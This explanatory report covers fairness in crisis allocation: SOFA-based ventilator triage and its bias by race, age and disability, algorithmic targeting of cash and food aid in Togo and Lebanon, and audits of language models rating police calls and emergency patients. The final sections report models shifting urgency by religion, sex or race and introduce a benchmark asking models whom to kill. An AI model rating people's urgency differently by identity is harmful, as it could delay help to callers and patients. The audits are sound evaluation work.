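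Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested how much of the error age explains. They studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between 2020 and 2022, and chose the sample so that 90% of admissions had COVID. In the Chicago area, where they built their model, SOFA predicted that 23.6% of Black patients' episodes of life support would end in death or a move to hospice. Adding age lowered the prediction to 22.7%, but the true figure was 20.5%. In the St Louis area, where they tested the model, adding age lowered the prediction from 13.6% to 13.4%, but the true figure was 12.0%. Age therefore explained less than a third of the error in both areas.

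### Who would have gone without a ventilator?

A miscalibrated score matters only if it changes who gets treatment. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to real rationing. It covers six Boston-area hospitals where staff scored intensive care patients in April and May 2020 in case ventilators ran out, which they never did. The scores combined SOFA with points for other serious illnesses or short life expectancy, and the analysis included the 498 patients with complete scores.

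Of the 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2%) fell in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients. The "nearly twice" finding comes from this difference, but it is fragile. If one of those 12 patients had scored slightly better, the difference would not have passed the usual test of statistical significance. The difference between Black patients and white patients alone did not pass that test.

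The Boston score also showed no clear sign of being inaccurate for Black patients. It separated those who died from those who survived about equally well among Black and white patients, and calibration tests found no significant error, although 79 patients are too few to rule one out. Black patients were sicker by the rule's measure, and COVID accounts for much of the difference, since 72% of them had it, compared with 32% of white patients. If the result is real, it fits the complaint about earlier injustice better than the complaint about a faulty formula.

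Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, found no similar disparity in two Miami hospitals. They followed 1,127 patients between May and July 2020 under a rule much like Boston's. On their worst day, 7.7% of Black patients and 7.7% of white patients fell in the lowest priority group. After adjustment for age, income and other factors, Black and white patients had the same priority scores on average, with a margin of error of about 12% either way.

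The Miami sample was larger than Boston's and included four times as many Black patients, so it is better evidence about how Black and white patients ranked. But it can't show that the rule was fair, because the researchers did not compare scores with deaths. If Black patients in Miami had a lower risk of death than their scores suggested, they should have ranked higher than white patients, and equal ranking would have hidden the error.

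The two studies also covered different kinds of patients. The Boston study included only intensive care patients, with or without COVID. The Miami study included COVID patients on ordinary wards, many of whom were well enough to be in the top group regardless of race. Both studies left out people who never reached hospital, who may have been the worst served.

The mix of patients can reverse the result. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (2024) simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients, some with COVID and some without. SOFA alone gave ventilators to 52% of Black patients, slightly more than the 50% expected from a lottery. A rule based on age gave them to 60% of Black patients, 65% of Hispanic patients and 47% of white patients, presumably because the white patients were older.

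### Different rules choose different patients

Black patients' chances also depend on which rule their hospital adopts. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied two well-known rules to 40,439 intensive care admissions from before the pandemic. New York State's guideline excludes patients with any of a few almost immediately fatal conditions and ranks the rest by SOFA. The other rule, a points system by Douglas White and Bernard Lo that was a forerunner of the Pittsburgh policy, adds points for chronic illness.

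New York's rule put 3,612 admissions in the lowest priority group, and the White and Lo rule put 1,738 there. Only 655 admissions were in both groups. As many as 1,434 of the admissions in New York's lowest group would have been in the highest group under the White and Lo rule. Black patients made up about 12.7% of all admissions, so they were slightly underrepresented in the lowest group under New York's rule (12.4%) and slightly overrepresented under the White and Lo rule (14.0%).

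Both rules would also have turned away many patients who received ventilators and survived. Of the patients each rule would have given the lowest priority, 39% under New York's and 56% under White and Lo's survived to leave hospital. Rationing would have put these survivors' lives at risk.

Walsh and colleagues found a more serious problem when they simulated New York's guideline with 674 patients from one hospital system in spring 2020. Under the guideline, a patient gets a ventilator for a trial period and can lose it to someone else if their score stays high or gets worse. In a simulated 15-day crisis, about 164 patients went without a ventilator, nearly all because the hospital took away one they were already using. In reality, 44% of these patients had survived, compared with only about 35% of those who would have received the ventilators instead, although the difference could be due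 to chance.

The rule chose at random among patients in its lowest category, even though some were much sicker than others. When the researchers instead ranked those patients by their current score, only 25% of the people who went without had actually survived, so the original rule did not save as many lives as it could have. Neither version appeared to worsen racial disparities. Black patients were 12.2% of the sample and 11.6% of those who went without under the original rule, though a third of the patients had no recorded race.

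Missing measurements also changed the results. Most of these studies counted a missing value as normal, which gives it zero points. In New York, about 31% of the patients in the top category when they first went on a ventilator lacked at least three of the six organ scores. Of these patients, only 20% survived, compared with 40% of the top category as a whole. Some very sick people had apparently been placed in the top category because nobody had tested them. If doctors test one group less often than another, counting missing values as normal will favour that group at first assessment. It could count against them later, when the first full set of tests makes them appear to be getting worse.

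A patient's score also depends on when the measurements are taken. When Wunsch and colleagues used the worst measurements from a patient's first day in intensive care instead of the earliest, the score changed for 60% of admissions.

Software solves few of these problems. At Yale, a program recalculated every patient's score every four hours. It replaced missing values with earlier ones up to 72 hours old, or with zero if there were none. Roy and colleagues report that when five doctors calculated 50 scores by hand, the median difference from the program's scores was zero points. The program added correctly, but this comparison did not test whether the total predicts death.

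### Disability and age

Some plans disadvantaged people much more openly. Alabama's 2010 ventilator plan allowed hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with profound intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia. Disability advocates filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Office for Civil Rights in March 2020, and the state withdrew the plan in April. The medical case against the rule was also strong, because an intellectual disability does little to predict whether a ventilator will help someone survive pneumonia.

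New York's exclusion criteria are easier to defend because they are tied to the chance of survival. In the data Wunsch and colleagues used, 5.4% of admissions met one, most often because of a cardiac arrest that nobody witnessed or that doctors could not reverse.

A score can disadvantage disabled people even if disability is not one of its criteria. The Glasgow Coma Scale gives up to 5 of its 15 points for speech. A fully alert person who has never been able to speak gets only 1 of those 5. Their total is then 11, which adds two points to their SOFA score. This is the same error as Ben's kidney points, and a triage team could correct it by scoring only changes from the person's usual condition. It is hard to say how often the error would have kept someone from getting a ventilator. Gershengorn and colleagues had no data on disability, and Tolchin and colleagues called for research on it.

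Age raises a harder problem because it does predict survival. Using age to predict survival is different from giving younger people priority because they have had less life. In 2020 the Office for Civil Rights warned against denying people care because their disability or age was judged to make them worth less. Many states then gave age less weight in their plans or removed it, although the guidance was not binding.

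Hermsen and colleagues argue that this was a mistake. In the St Louis data, SOFA predicted that 13% of life-support episodes among patients under 40 would end in death, but only 5% did. For patients over 80 it predicted 14%, and the true figure was 31%. The researchers proposed a new score:

priority score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Under a triage score that combines SOFA with age, a 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 gets 13.1 and an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets 21.1. Lower scores have priority, so the younger patient goes first, although SOFA alone would put the older patient first. Adding age raised accuracy in St Louis from 0.54 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

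The gain is real, but 0.62 is still poor. The 0.54 is more troubling because it means SOFA ranked the patients who most needed life support hardly better than chance. New York's three broad SOFA categories did even worse, at 0.51. The argument for tolerating an unfair score is that it saves lives, and that argument is weak if the score barely predicts who will live. Boston's combined score did much better, at 0.79, but its test included many patients who did not need a ventilator, and groups that include mildly ill people are usually easier to rank.

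### Three proposed repairs

The most direct way to recalibrate the score is to set a different cut-off for Black patients, as in the two-point adjustment that Miller and colleagues tested. Hermsen and colleagues reject race as an input for practical, political and legal reasons, and would change the underlying score instead. One option is to compare a patient's creatinine with their own usual level. In the invented example, Ben's score would fall from 8 to 6 and he would get the ventilator. But the comparison requires an earlier blood test, which people with little access to doctors are less likely to have. Correcting only the kidney points would also leave the clotting points unchanged, and these understate Black patients' risk.

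An international group published a revised score, SOFA-2, in October 2025. According to *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, it draws on 3.34 million patient encounters and keeps the same six organ systems, with new variables and thresholds. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that SOFA-2 ranks patients by risk of death slightly better than the old score (0.79 compared with 0.77).

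Although SOFA-2 ranks patients better, it may still overestimate or underestimate the risk of death for some groups. Its developers also tested it against deaths in intensive care. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* objects that this outcome depends partly on when hospitals discharge people and misses later deaths. A hospital that wants to use SOFA-2 for triage should first compare predicted and actual deaths by race, age and disability among patients who need life support.

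Triage points for chronic illness, which are meant to reflect long-term survival, count against groups that have more of it. In the national data from Miller and colleagues, the chronic illness part of the Pennsylvania rule lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of white patients, but in Miami it lowered the priority of 16% of both. Removing these points would therefore help Black patients in some places and do little in others, and it would not correct any error in SOFA.

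During the Boston study, Massachusetts compromised after protests and replaced its list of chronic illnesses with doctors' estimates of life expectancy. Under the old version, 3 of 35 Black patients got the worst score for long-term survival, compared with 14 of 129 white patients. Under the new one, it was 9 of 44 compared with 26 of 169. The share was therefore slightly lower for Black patients before the change and slightly higher after it. The numbers are far too small to show that the change did harm, but they are no evidence that it helped.

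Tolchin and colleagues suggest giving patients from deprived areas slightly higher priority, but leave the effect on racial gaps to future research. The Pittsburgh policy already does this by subtracting a point from these patients' triage scores. The adjustment avoids using race, but it corrects a miscalibrated score poorly. If, for example, 60% of Black patients and 20% of white patients lived in deprived areas, 40% of Black patients would get no correction and 20% of white patients would get one they didn't need.

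A one-point adjustment in the Pittsburgh table is also too large to correct this error. SOFA overstated Black patients' risk by two or three percentage points in the Midwestern hospitals, but one point in the table can outweigh a difference in risk of almost 50 percentage points.

The adjustment makes more sense as compensation for earlier disadvantage, which a perfectly accurate score would still reflect. Even then, it should go to people the rule would otherwise put behind. In Boston, the 127 patients from the most vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores than everyone else, so a deduction would have moved them ahead of other patients without closing a measured gap. A hospital could defend that by arguing that poor neighbourhoods suffered more from the pandemic as a whole, but it would have to accept that some ventilators would go to patients with a lower chance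 of survival.

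## Who is left out when algorithms target food and cash aid?

Algorithms that target aid mostly miss poor households whose data make them look better off than they are, and people who get no score because they have no phone, registration or matching record. In the best-studied case, a pandemic cash programme in Togo, a machine-learning model missed an estimated 53% of the poorest phone users. The other methods available to the government would have missed more. But many more poor people dropped out before the model ranked anyone.

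Unlike most pandemic triage rules, the algorithms that target food and cash aid have actually been used to decide who gets help. Their error rates are still mostly estimates, because researchers can only test a formula on households whose poverty they have measured another way.

### How a proxy means test works

A tax office in a rich country can look up a family's income, but no such record exists where most work is informal and many families eat what they grow. A full interview about what a household consumes can take three hours, so a *proxy means test* replaces it with a short list of traits that are easy to see or ask about. *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017) describes a typical test as 10 to 30 questions, such as what the roof is made of and whether the children go to school.

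Researchers survey a sample of households in detail, recording their spending and traits, and use a regression to find how to weight each trait to best predict spending. For everyone else who might get aid, staff then record only the traits, and a formula uses the weights to turn these into a score. The agency ranks the households by score and helps the poorest-ranked until it runs out of places.

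Suppose the formula starts at $90 a month per person, subtracts $8 for each child and adds $25 for a car. A family with three children and a car scores $91, and the same family without a car scores $66. If only families below $71 get aid, the first family gets none because of its car, even if the car broke down last year and the family now spends $60 per person.

Such mistakes are common because household traits predict poverty only roughly. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes three proxy means tests that WFP used in Lebanon, built from a survey of about 3,600 households and 293 possible predictors. The best model of spending explained 56% of the variation among households outside the data used to fit it. No model explained more than 27% of the variation in a score of how well families ate.

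Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 400 of them poor, and an agency has 400 places in its aid program. If the agency's formula gives 280 places to poor households and 120 to households that are not poor, it leaves out 120 of the 400 poor households, an exclusion error of 30%. The inclusion error, the share of recipients who are not poor, is also 120 out of 400, or 30%. The two rates match because there are as many places as poor households, so each place given to a household that is not poor leaves a poor one without aid. Random selection would give 60% for both, on average.

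If the number of places falls by half, to 200, and seven in ten recipients are still poor, 140 poor households get aid and 260 do not. Inclusion error stays at 30%, but exclusion error rises to 65%. Even a perfect formula would leave out 200 poor households, or 50%. A real formula may be somewhat more accurate at the very top of its list, where the poorest households are easier to tell apart from comfortable ones. If 160 of the 200 places went to poor households, exclusion error would be 60%.

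### Phone records in Togo

When Covid reached Togo in March 2020, the government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. In April it launched a cash programme called Novissi, which used a voter register to find people around the capital, Lomé, who had declared an informal occupation. About 510,000 people received roughly $20 a month through their phones. The government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers to reach the rural poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the researchers developed and how it performed.

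To target the programme, the government first picked the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units. It used machine-learning estimates, based on satellite images, of the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in the country.

The programme then chose people within those areas. In September 2020 interviewers called 8,915 phone subscribers, and the researchers estimated each one's consumption using a proxy means test based on 12 traits. They matched these estimates to records from Togo's two phone companies, which showed when, where and for how long people called, and how they used texts, mobile data and mobile money. The team trained a machine-learning model to estimate consumption from roughly a thousand features of each person's phone use, then used it to score every subscriber in the country. The programme had money for the poorest 29% of those who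 registered.

Much of the model's predictive power came from location. Predictions based only on where people made calls had a correlation of 0.35 with the survey's poverty estimates, compared with 0.41 for the full model.

Aiken and colleagues then simulated how many of the poorest 29% each method would have missed in the rural programme and in a hypothetical national one.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, imagined national programme |
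|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
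| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the model left out about a fifth fewer poor people than choosing the poorest cantons would have. In the national simulation, it beat that rule by only two percentage points, and choosing farm workers would have done slightly better than the model. The informal-worker rule did worse than a random draw, but the government had designed it for people who lost work in the lockdown, not for the poorest.

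The last three methods in the table needed a full register of households, which Togo lacked. With such a register, a proxy means test would have missed 37% of the poorest, compared with 50% for phone records. The 37% figure is optimistic, because the researchers fitted and tested the proxy means formula on the same recent survey, while governments often use formulas that are years old.

The 53% figure also depends on an estimate of who was poorest. The phone survey did not measure consumption, so "the poorest" in the rural programme means the people whom a proxy means test ranked as poorest. That test explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built for rural areas explained only 17%. Because the model was trained to predict the test's estimates, it is less certain how many of the truly poorest villagers it found.

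### Who never reached the model

Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the model wrongly excluded women more often than men, or that it made large errors against particular ethnic groups, religions or age groups. No method selected every group exactly in proportion to its poverty, and choosing recipients by area produced the largest gaps. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) found that the model was more accurate in some regions than in others.

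But these fairness checks covered only households with a phone number that matched the companies' records. In the national survey of 2018–19, 71% of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33% of rural women. Average daily consumption was $2.56 per person in households that gave interviewers a number and $1.75 in those that didn't. A programme can therefore favour men overall even if its model treats male and female phone owners equally.

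A different formula would not have fixed this, because Novissi paid people through their phones. People could register their own SIM card on a borrowed phone, which probably helped some women, but they still needed the card and a voter ID, and had to read well enough to use the menus.

About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then identified 47% of the poorest registrants. If poor people registered as often and as successfully as everyone else, about 29 of every 100 poor voters completed registration, and the model identified 14 of them. A perfect model could have identified all 29. Registering more people could have helped more, though it would also have required more money.

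### How quickly scores go out of date

A score describes a household at one moment, but people later lose jobs, fall ill or move. In Togo, when either the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10 to 14%. This drop was nearly as large as the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

Neighbours' judgements about who is poor seem to stay accurate for longer than proxy means tests do. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) summarises research in Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test at first identified poor households better than their communities did. After a year the communities' choices were more accurate, partly because villagers had given weight to traits that predicted future poverty. Both methods became less accurate over time, so both need fresh data.

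War can make a register out of date much faster. WFP collected its Lebanese household data in August and September 2023. A year later, fighting with Israel displaced more than a quarter of the people in Lebanon. WFP responded with emergency cash for households that were in the worst-affected areas and not already receiving its food.

### Who lost food aid in Lebanon

In January 2024, funding cuts forced WFP to reduce one group of Lebanese recipients from 58,501 households to 25,160. The agency used the cut to run an experiment, in which Baliki and colleagues divided the households at random into four equal groups and applied a different method in each to choose who would keep their monthly food parcels.

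Three groups had proxy means tests, which predicted spending, diet, or a combination of spending, diet and ability to cope with shocks. The fourth had a points score based on the views of 28 experts. It gave a household 27 points for having no income and 15 for being headed by a woman, and subtracted 27 for owning a car. Each method kept the 43% of households it ranked neediest.

Only 13% of households would have kept their food under all four methods, and 26% would have lost it under all four. For the other 61%, the outcome depended on which group they were in. Women headed 53% of the households that kept their food under the experts' score, but only 25 to 32% of those that kept it under the proxy means tests. Far more households with an unemployed head also kept their food under the experts' score.

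Baliki and colleagues conclude that the experts' score was less accurate than the other methods. Thirty-eight percent of the households it dropped had fewer possessions than the median household, compared with 30% under the other methods, and more of the households it dropped appealed. This evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because WFP's data on the full population covered what people owned but not how well they ate.

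After about six and twelve months, the four groups had similar average diets, food spending and mental health. The choice of method may still have mattered a great deal to individual families. Each group kept the same number of recipients, and a group average does not change when a meal goes to one family instead of another.

Because the method was chosen at random, the researchers could also compare households that lost their aid with similar ones that kept it. After six months, those that lost it scored 3% lower for food consumption and ate noticeably fewer beans and lentils. They spent about $13 more a month on food, mostly on credit, but this extra spending replaced only about 40% of the value of a parcel. After a year, they were borrowing food and skipping meals more often than households that still got parcels. They were also less satisfied with their lives and trusted aid agencies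 less.

The effects after a year are probably underestimates, since by then 74% of the households that had lost food aid had received emergency cash. The comparison also leaves out the 13% of households that every method ranked as needy, because none of them lost their parcels. Among households that three of the four methods would have kept, those that lost aid did not spend significantly more on food in the first six months. A randomly chosen group of 960 households got six months' warning and six more months of food, but a year after the main cut they were faring much like those that had lost aid immediately.

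### Errors that WFP does not count

WFP rarely has good data on the people it leaves out. A global evaluation of its targeting between 2019 and May 2025 found that the agency does not systematically collect data on inclusion and exclusion errors, as earlier audits had also found (WFP, 2026). Of the seven countries studied closely, only Jordan had a system that compared food insecurity among recipients and non-recipients. WFP (2026) still concluded that the agency's methods are largely appropriate for reaching the most vulnerable people, but this conclusion is based on interviews, documents and staff opinion, so it doesn't show how many people the agency missed.

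WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) explains how country offices can start measuring who is wrongly excluded from or included in aid. A *design error* comes from the criteria themselves, as when a formula classifies a hungry family as not in need. An *implementation error* occurs when staff or partners misapply the criteria, for example by leaving a qualifying family off the list or giving in to local pressure to add someone else. In the note's example, 900 of 1,000 eligible households receive aid, and so do 350 ineligible ones. The implementation exclusion error is 10%, the share of eligible households that receive no aid. The inclusion error is 28%, because 350 of the 1,250 households receiving aid are ineligible.

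An office that surveys only aid recipients can find people who should not be on the list, but not people who were wrongly left off it. To measure both types of error, it also has to survey people who do not receive aid, and record each person's need and whether they meet the criteria. Surveying non-recipients costs more, which may be why so few offices do it.

The note's method does not count households that WFP drops for lack of money as errors. The note calls them "excluded by design" and recommends reporting them separately. In the example with 200 places, 200 of the 400 poor households fall into this category. If the 140 poor recipients are all among the 200 households that the agency meant to reach, it has missed 60 of those, and its exclusion error is 30%. The error was also 30% before the cut, but the cut has more than doubled the number of poor households without aid, from 120 to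 260. The method is a fair way to judge a formula, because a formula does not control how much food is available. But a donor who sees only the 30% will not know about the increase.

In the note, WFP also tells offices never to accept an error rate of 50% or more, because selection would then be no better than random. That isn't true in general, because the error rate of a random draw depends on how many people are poor and how many places there are. In Togo, a random draw would have missed 70% of the poorest and the phone model missed 53%, so the model fails WFP's test even though it did much better than chance. If an agency has places for three-quarters of a population, a random draw misses only 25% of those in need, so a formula that missed 40% would pass the test but do worse than chance.

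### Losing aid because of a bad record

A poor household can meet every criterion and still get nothing if its details do not match a database. In Togo, 27% of the registrations in November and December 2020 did not match any phone records from the months the model used. Aiken and colleagues think most of these people had bought new SIM cards or registered with ones they seldom used. Without a phone history they had no poverty score, so the estimate that 14 in 100 poor voters got through is probably too high.

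The voter register caused a similar problem. About 10% of the people surveyed said they lived outside the area where they had registered to vote. Someone who had moved to a poor canton after the register was last updated could therefore fail to qualify, while someone who had left one could still apply.

Biometric checks and de-duplication can also wrongly exclude people. A fingerprint reader may reject the right person, and software that searches for duplicates may treat two people as one. If a check wrongly rejected just 1% of genuine recipients, a programme for 2 million people would turn away 20,000. WFP's count of the duplicate identities it has deactivated in Somalia does not show how many belonged to people who lost aid by mistake. The agency does not routinely measure exclusion errors, so it is hard to know whether such cases are rare.

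Weak checks also let some people collect twice while others go without. WFP's evaluation found that offices use de-duplication unevenly, partly because some do not use digital registration and the agency's data systems connect poorly. Mistakes are hard to reverse because offices often have no spare places for people with valid appeals. *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment*, by GPPi, the research institute that carried out the evaluation, lists outdated data among the causes of error and adds that how well staff carry out a method often matters more than which method they choose.

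### Formulas, neighbours or payments for everyone

Speed is the best argument for using an algorithm in an emergency. Togo's phone survey took two weeks, and the model could then score more than 5 million subscribers without home visits. This approach could be accurate enough in other countries too. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found that in Afghanistan, phone records identified the very poorest households almost as well as data on possessions or consumption did. That result applied only to households with phones, and *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the warning that such systems may miss the most marginalised people where few people own phones.

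A formula also applies the same weights to everyone. The most common alternative at WFP is community-based selection, in which local people help decide who is neediest. The agency's evaluation found that this process varied greatly from place to place. Some communities had no safeguards against powerful residents favouring their own, and women sometimes had little real influence.

Baliki and colleagues report that, in earlier trials, formula-based proxy means tests were only slightly more precise than community selection or simple categories, and the programmes' overall impact did not differ significantly. Communities also tend to accept their own choices more readily than those made by a formula. There is no good evidence on which method is cheaper.

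One trial that Baliki and colleagues cite used a model to choose the people who would gain most from aid rather than the poorest. This increased the programme's impact but may have left out some of the neediest. Allocating ventilators raises the same conflict between helping those in greatest need and helping those who would benefit most.

WFP offices increasingly combine methods. In Haiti, communities review lists drawn from a social register. In Lebanon, Baliki and colleagues recommend giving priority to households that several methods rank as needy, because those households coped worst without aid. This would make the result depend less on the choice of formula, but it would not help a family whose details are wrong in the data that all the formulas share. A check by neighbours is therefore probably more useful than another formula.

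Universal payments avoid ranking people, but each person gets less from a fixed budget. Aiken and colleagues simulated dividing $4 million among the 154,238 people registered for Novissi. An equal split would give each about $26, while paying only 29% of them would give each recipient about $89. The simulation assumed that an extra dollar does more good for a poorer person. Under that assumption, every targeting method tested could do better than paying everyone, provided that the planner chose the right number of recipients. The simulation included only people who had registered by phone, so even its universal payment would have missed most poor voters.

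Spreading food aid thinly can mean that nobody gets enough. WFP has often cut rations instead of, or as well as, reducing the number of people it feeds. In 2023, more than 90% of its general food rations did not meet nutritional needs. WFP now warns in its guidance against going below 70% of daily requirements, allowing for what households can provide themselves. In the 1,000-household district, food for 400 full rations could provide 40% of a ration to every household or 70% to 571 households.

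Targeting is most useful when a minority of people are poor and their poverty is easy to detect. If 900 of the 1,000 households were poor, choosing recipients at random would produce an inclusion error of only 10%, and the agency might do more good by spending its survey budget on food.

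## Do language models treat identical emergency cases alike?

Language models do not always treat identical emergency cases alike. When a call plainly describes violence in progress, recent models give it nearly the same priority whoever is involved. When the urgency is unclear, mentioning someone's religion, sex or race often changes the priority. Whether it rises or falls varies between models, languages and even similar calls, and the change sometimes runs against the usual pattern of discrimination.

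All of this evidence comes from simulations. Some researchers used real hospital records, but no caller or patient waited longer because of the models' answers.

### Changing one detail

A *matched-pair test* gives a system two cases that are identical except for one trait. Suppose a caller reports that a man left a backpack in a subway station and walked away quickly. A researcher asks a model how urgent the call is, then adds that the man wore a turban and asks again. If the rating reliably rises, the turban must be the reason, because nothing else has changed.

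Matched pairs rule out other explanations more easily than studies of real patients do. In the Yale data on pandemic triage, for example, age may account for part of the apparent racial bias. In a matched pair, the researcher gives both patients the same age.

A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so researchers ask it many times. Comparing "a Black man" with "a white man" tests the effect of race, but comparing "a Black man" with "a man" also tests the effect of giving any description at all. A matched pair doesn't show which of the two ratings is right, and for some symptoms a patient's sex is a good medical reason for the ratings to differ.

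### Calls to the police

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 15 pairs of invented emergency calls in English and Mandarin. Five pairs tested the effect of Muslim dress or a Muslim name, five tested sex, and five tested whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. The models rated each call on a five-level scale adapted from one US dispatchers use. Level 1 calls need no officer, level 4 calls need officers immediately, and level 5 is for rare events that need specialists. The researchers gave each model both versions of each call 30 times in each language, varying the caller's opening and closing words, for 19,800 answers in total.

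Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. For these, the models almost always chose level 4, and the trait changed the average rating by only 0.015 of a level. The other nine pairs were more ambiguous, such as someone loitering near a monument or a neighbour with bruises. For these, the average change was 0.207 of a level, equivalent to about one answer in five moving by a full level. In 34 of the 198 combinations of model, call and language, the rating moved by at least half a level.

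The result for clear emergencies is only partly reassuring. About 46% of real calls graded on the original scale fall in level 4, so a centre without enough officers would still have to rank those calls, and the audit doesn't test whether models would do so fairly.

The size of the effect also depended on the trait and the language. The table shows the average change in level, ignoring its direction.

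| Trait | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim dress or name | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Sex | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Suspect described as Black | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The effect of sex doubled in Mandarin and the effect of race halved, but the averages across all traits were almost the same in the two languages, at 0.133 and 0.128. An auditor who looked only at those averages would miss both changes. Language may not be the only cause, because the translator also replaced the streets and institutions in the Mandarin calls with Chinese ones.

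The direction of the changes is harder to explain. In English, the average rating rose by 0.385 of a level when the man who left the bag in the subway seemed to be Muslim, but fell by 0.233 when the man loitering near a monument seemed to be Muslim. A simple stereotype of Muslims as dangerous would have raised both ratings. Most of the fall in the monument case came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered its rating by 1.67 levels in English and by two levels in Mandarin.

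When a caller reported being followed home by a man and described him as Black, the average English rating fell by 0.22 of a level. Guey and colleagues note that research on human dispatchers found racial bias in the opposite direction, and they suggest that developers may have overcorrected. But the comparison call gave no racial description, so adding any such description could account for part of the fall. Either way, the lower rating might delay help for the caller, whose own race is not given in the test.

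### Patients in the emergency department

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known medical test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account by Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. TechTarget reported that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that each case had 31 versions with different social identities and one control version with no identity.

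The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. They suggested mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was clinically justified (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*). They were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients.

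Because of these patterns, a poorer patient might miss a scan that would have found the problem. A homeless patient sent to urgent care too readily might undergo a pointless procedure and, in a full department, would also take a place from someone sicker. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to avoid bias, and UCSF reports that this reduced bias in 67% of cases.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 profiles of each of about 190 real emergency patients, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models then rated every profile from 1 (most urgent) to 5. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men an average of 3.05, although their symptoms were identical.

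Two of the seven models Lee and colleagues tested, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant differences between groups. White men came last in three of the seven, tying with Asian men in one. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that bias appeared in all the models and that white men were always the least favoured group. No model clearly reproduced the familiar pattern in which minority patients get less urgent ratings, so a hospital that checked only for that pattern could miss other differences.

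Asking a model to reason step by step before answering usually narrowed the gaps but made the ratings little more accurate. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men shrank from 0.67 to 0.23 of a level.

The same study also tested how well models cope with incomplete records and unfamiliar hospitals. The researchers trained conventional models on patients at one Korean hospital and tested them on patients at another. The best of these matched the experts' rating for 48% of patients. When GPT-4o was shown 40 similar past cases with each new one, it matched the rating for 61% or 72% of patients (the paper's tables give different figures). On US records from later years than the training data, the two approaches were equally accurate, at 68%.

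Without examples, GPT-4o tended to overrate the urgency of the Korean patients and underrate that of the US patients. It rated 35% of the Korean patients too urgent and 13% not urgent enough, compared with 11% and 32% of the US patients. Some of these errors may be the nurses' rather than the model's, because triage customs differ between hospitals and the US ratings came from nurses working in real time. Still, a hospital can't assume that a model that was overcautious in one place will be overcautious elsewhere.

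A much larger study shows how far models' ratings differ from doctors' even when patients' identities are not changed. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. They measured agreement with the doctors' ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest, at 0.467, and the fast version of GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.176. Each of the seven models, on average, rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did.

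Nedos and colleagues did not run a matched-pair test, and the hospital kept no record of ethnicity, so they could not check for ethnic bias. But they found that even DeepSeek rated nearly four in ten patients differently from the doctor. Ordinary disagreement on that scale probably affects far more people than a change of race or sex would, though it doesn't necessarily affect the same group each time.

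### Choosing who dies

Dispatch and triage tests have a model judge how urgent one case is, while White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) has it choose between people. In each of its 20 scenarios, the model must pick one of four people who differ in a single trait, such as nationality, religion, body type or political view. Some scenarios involve choosing whom to rescue, and others whom to target in a military attack. White Circle sells AI safety products, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems, but it has published its code and data for others to check.

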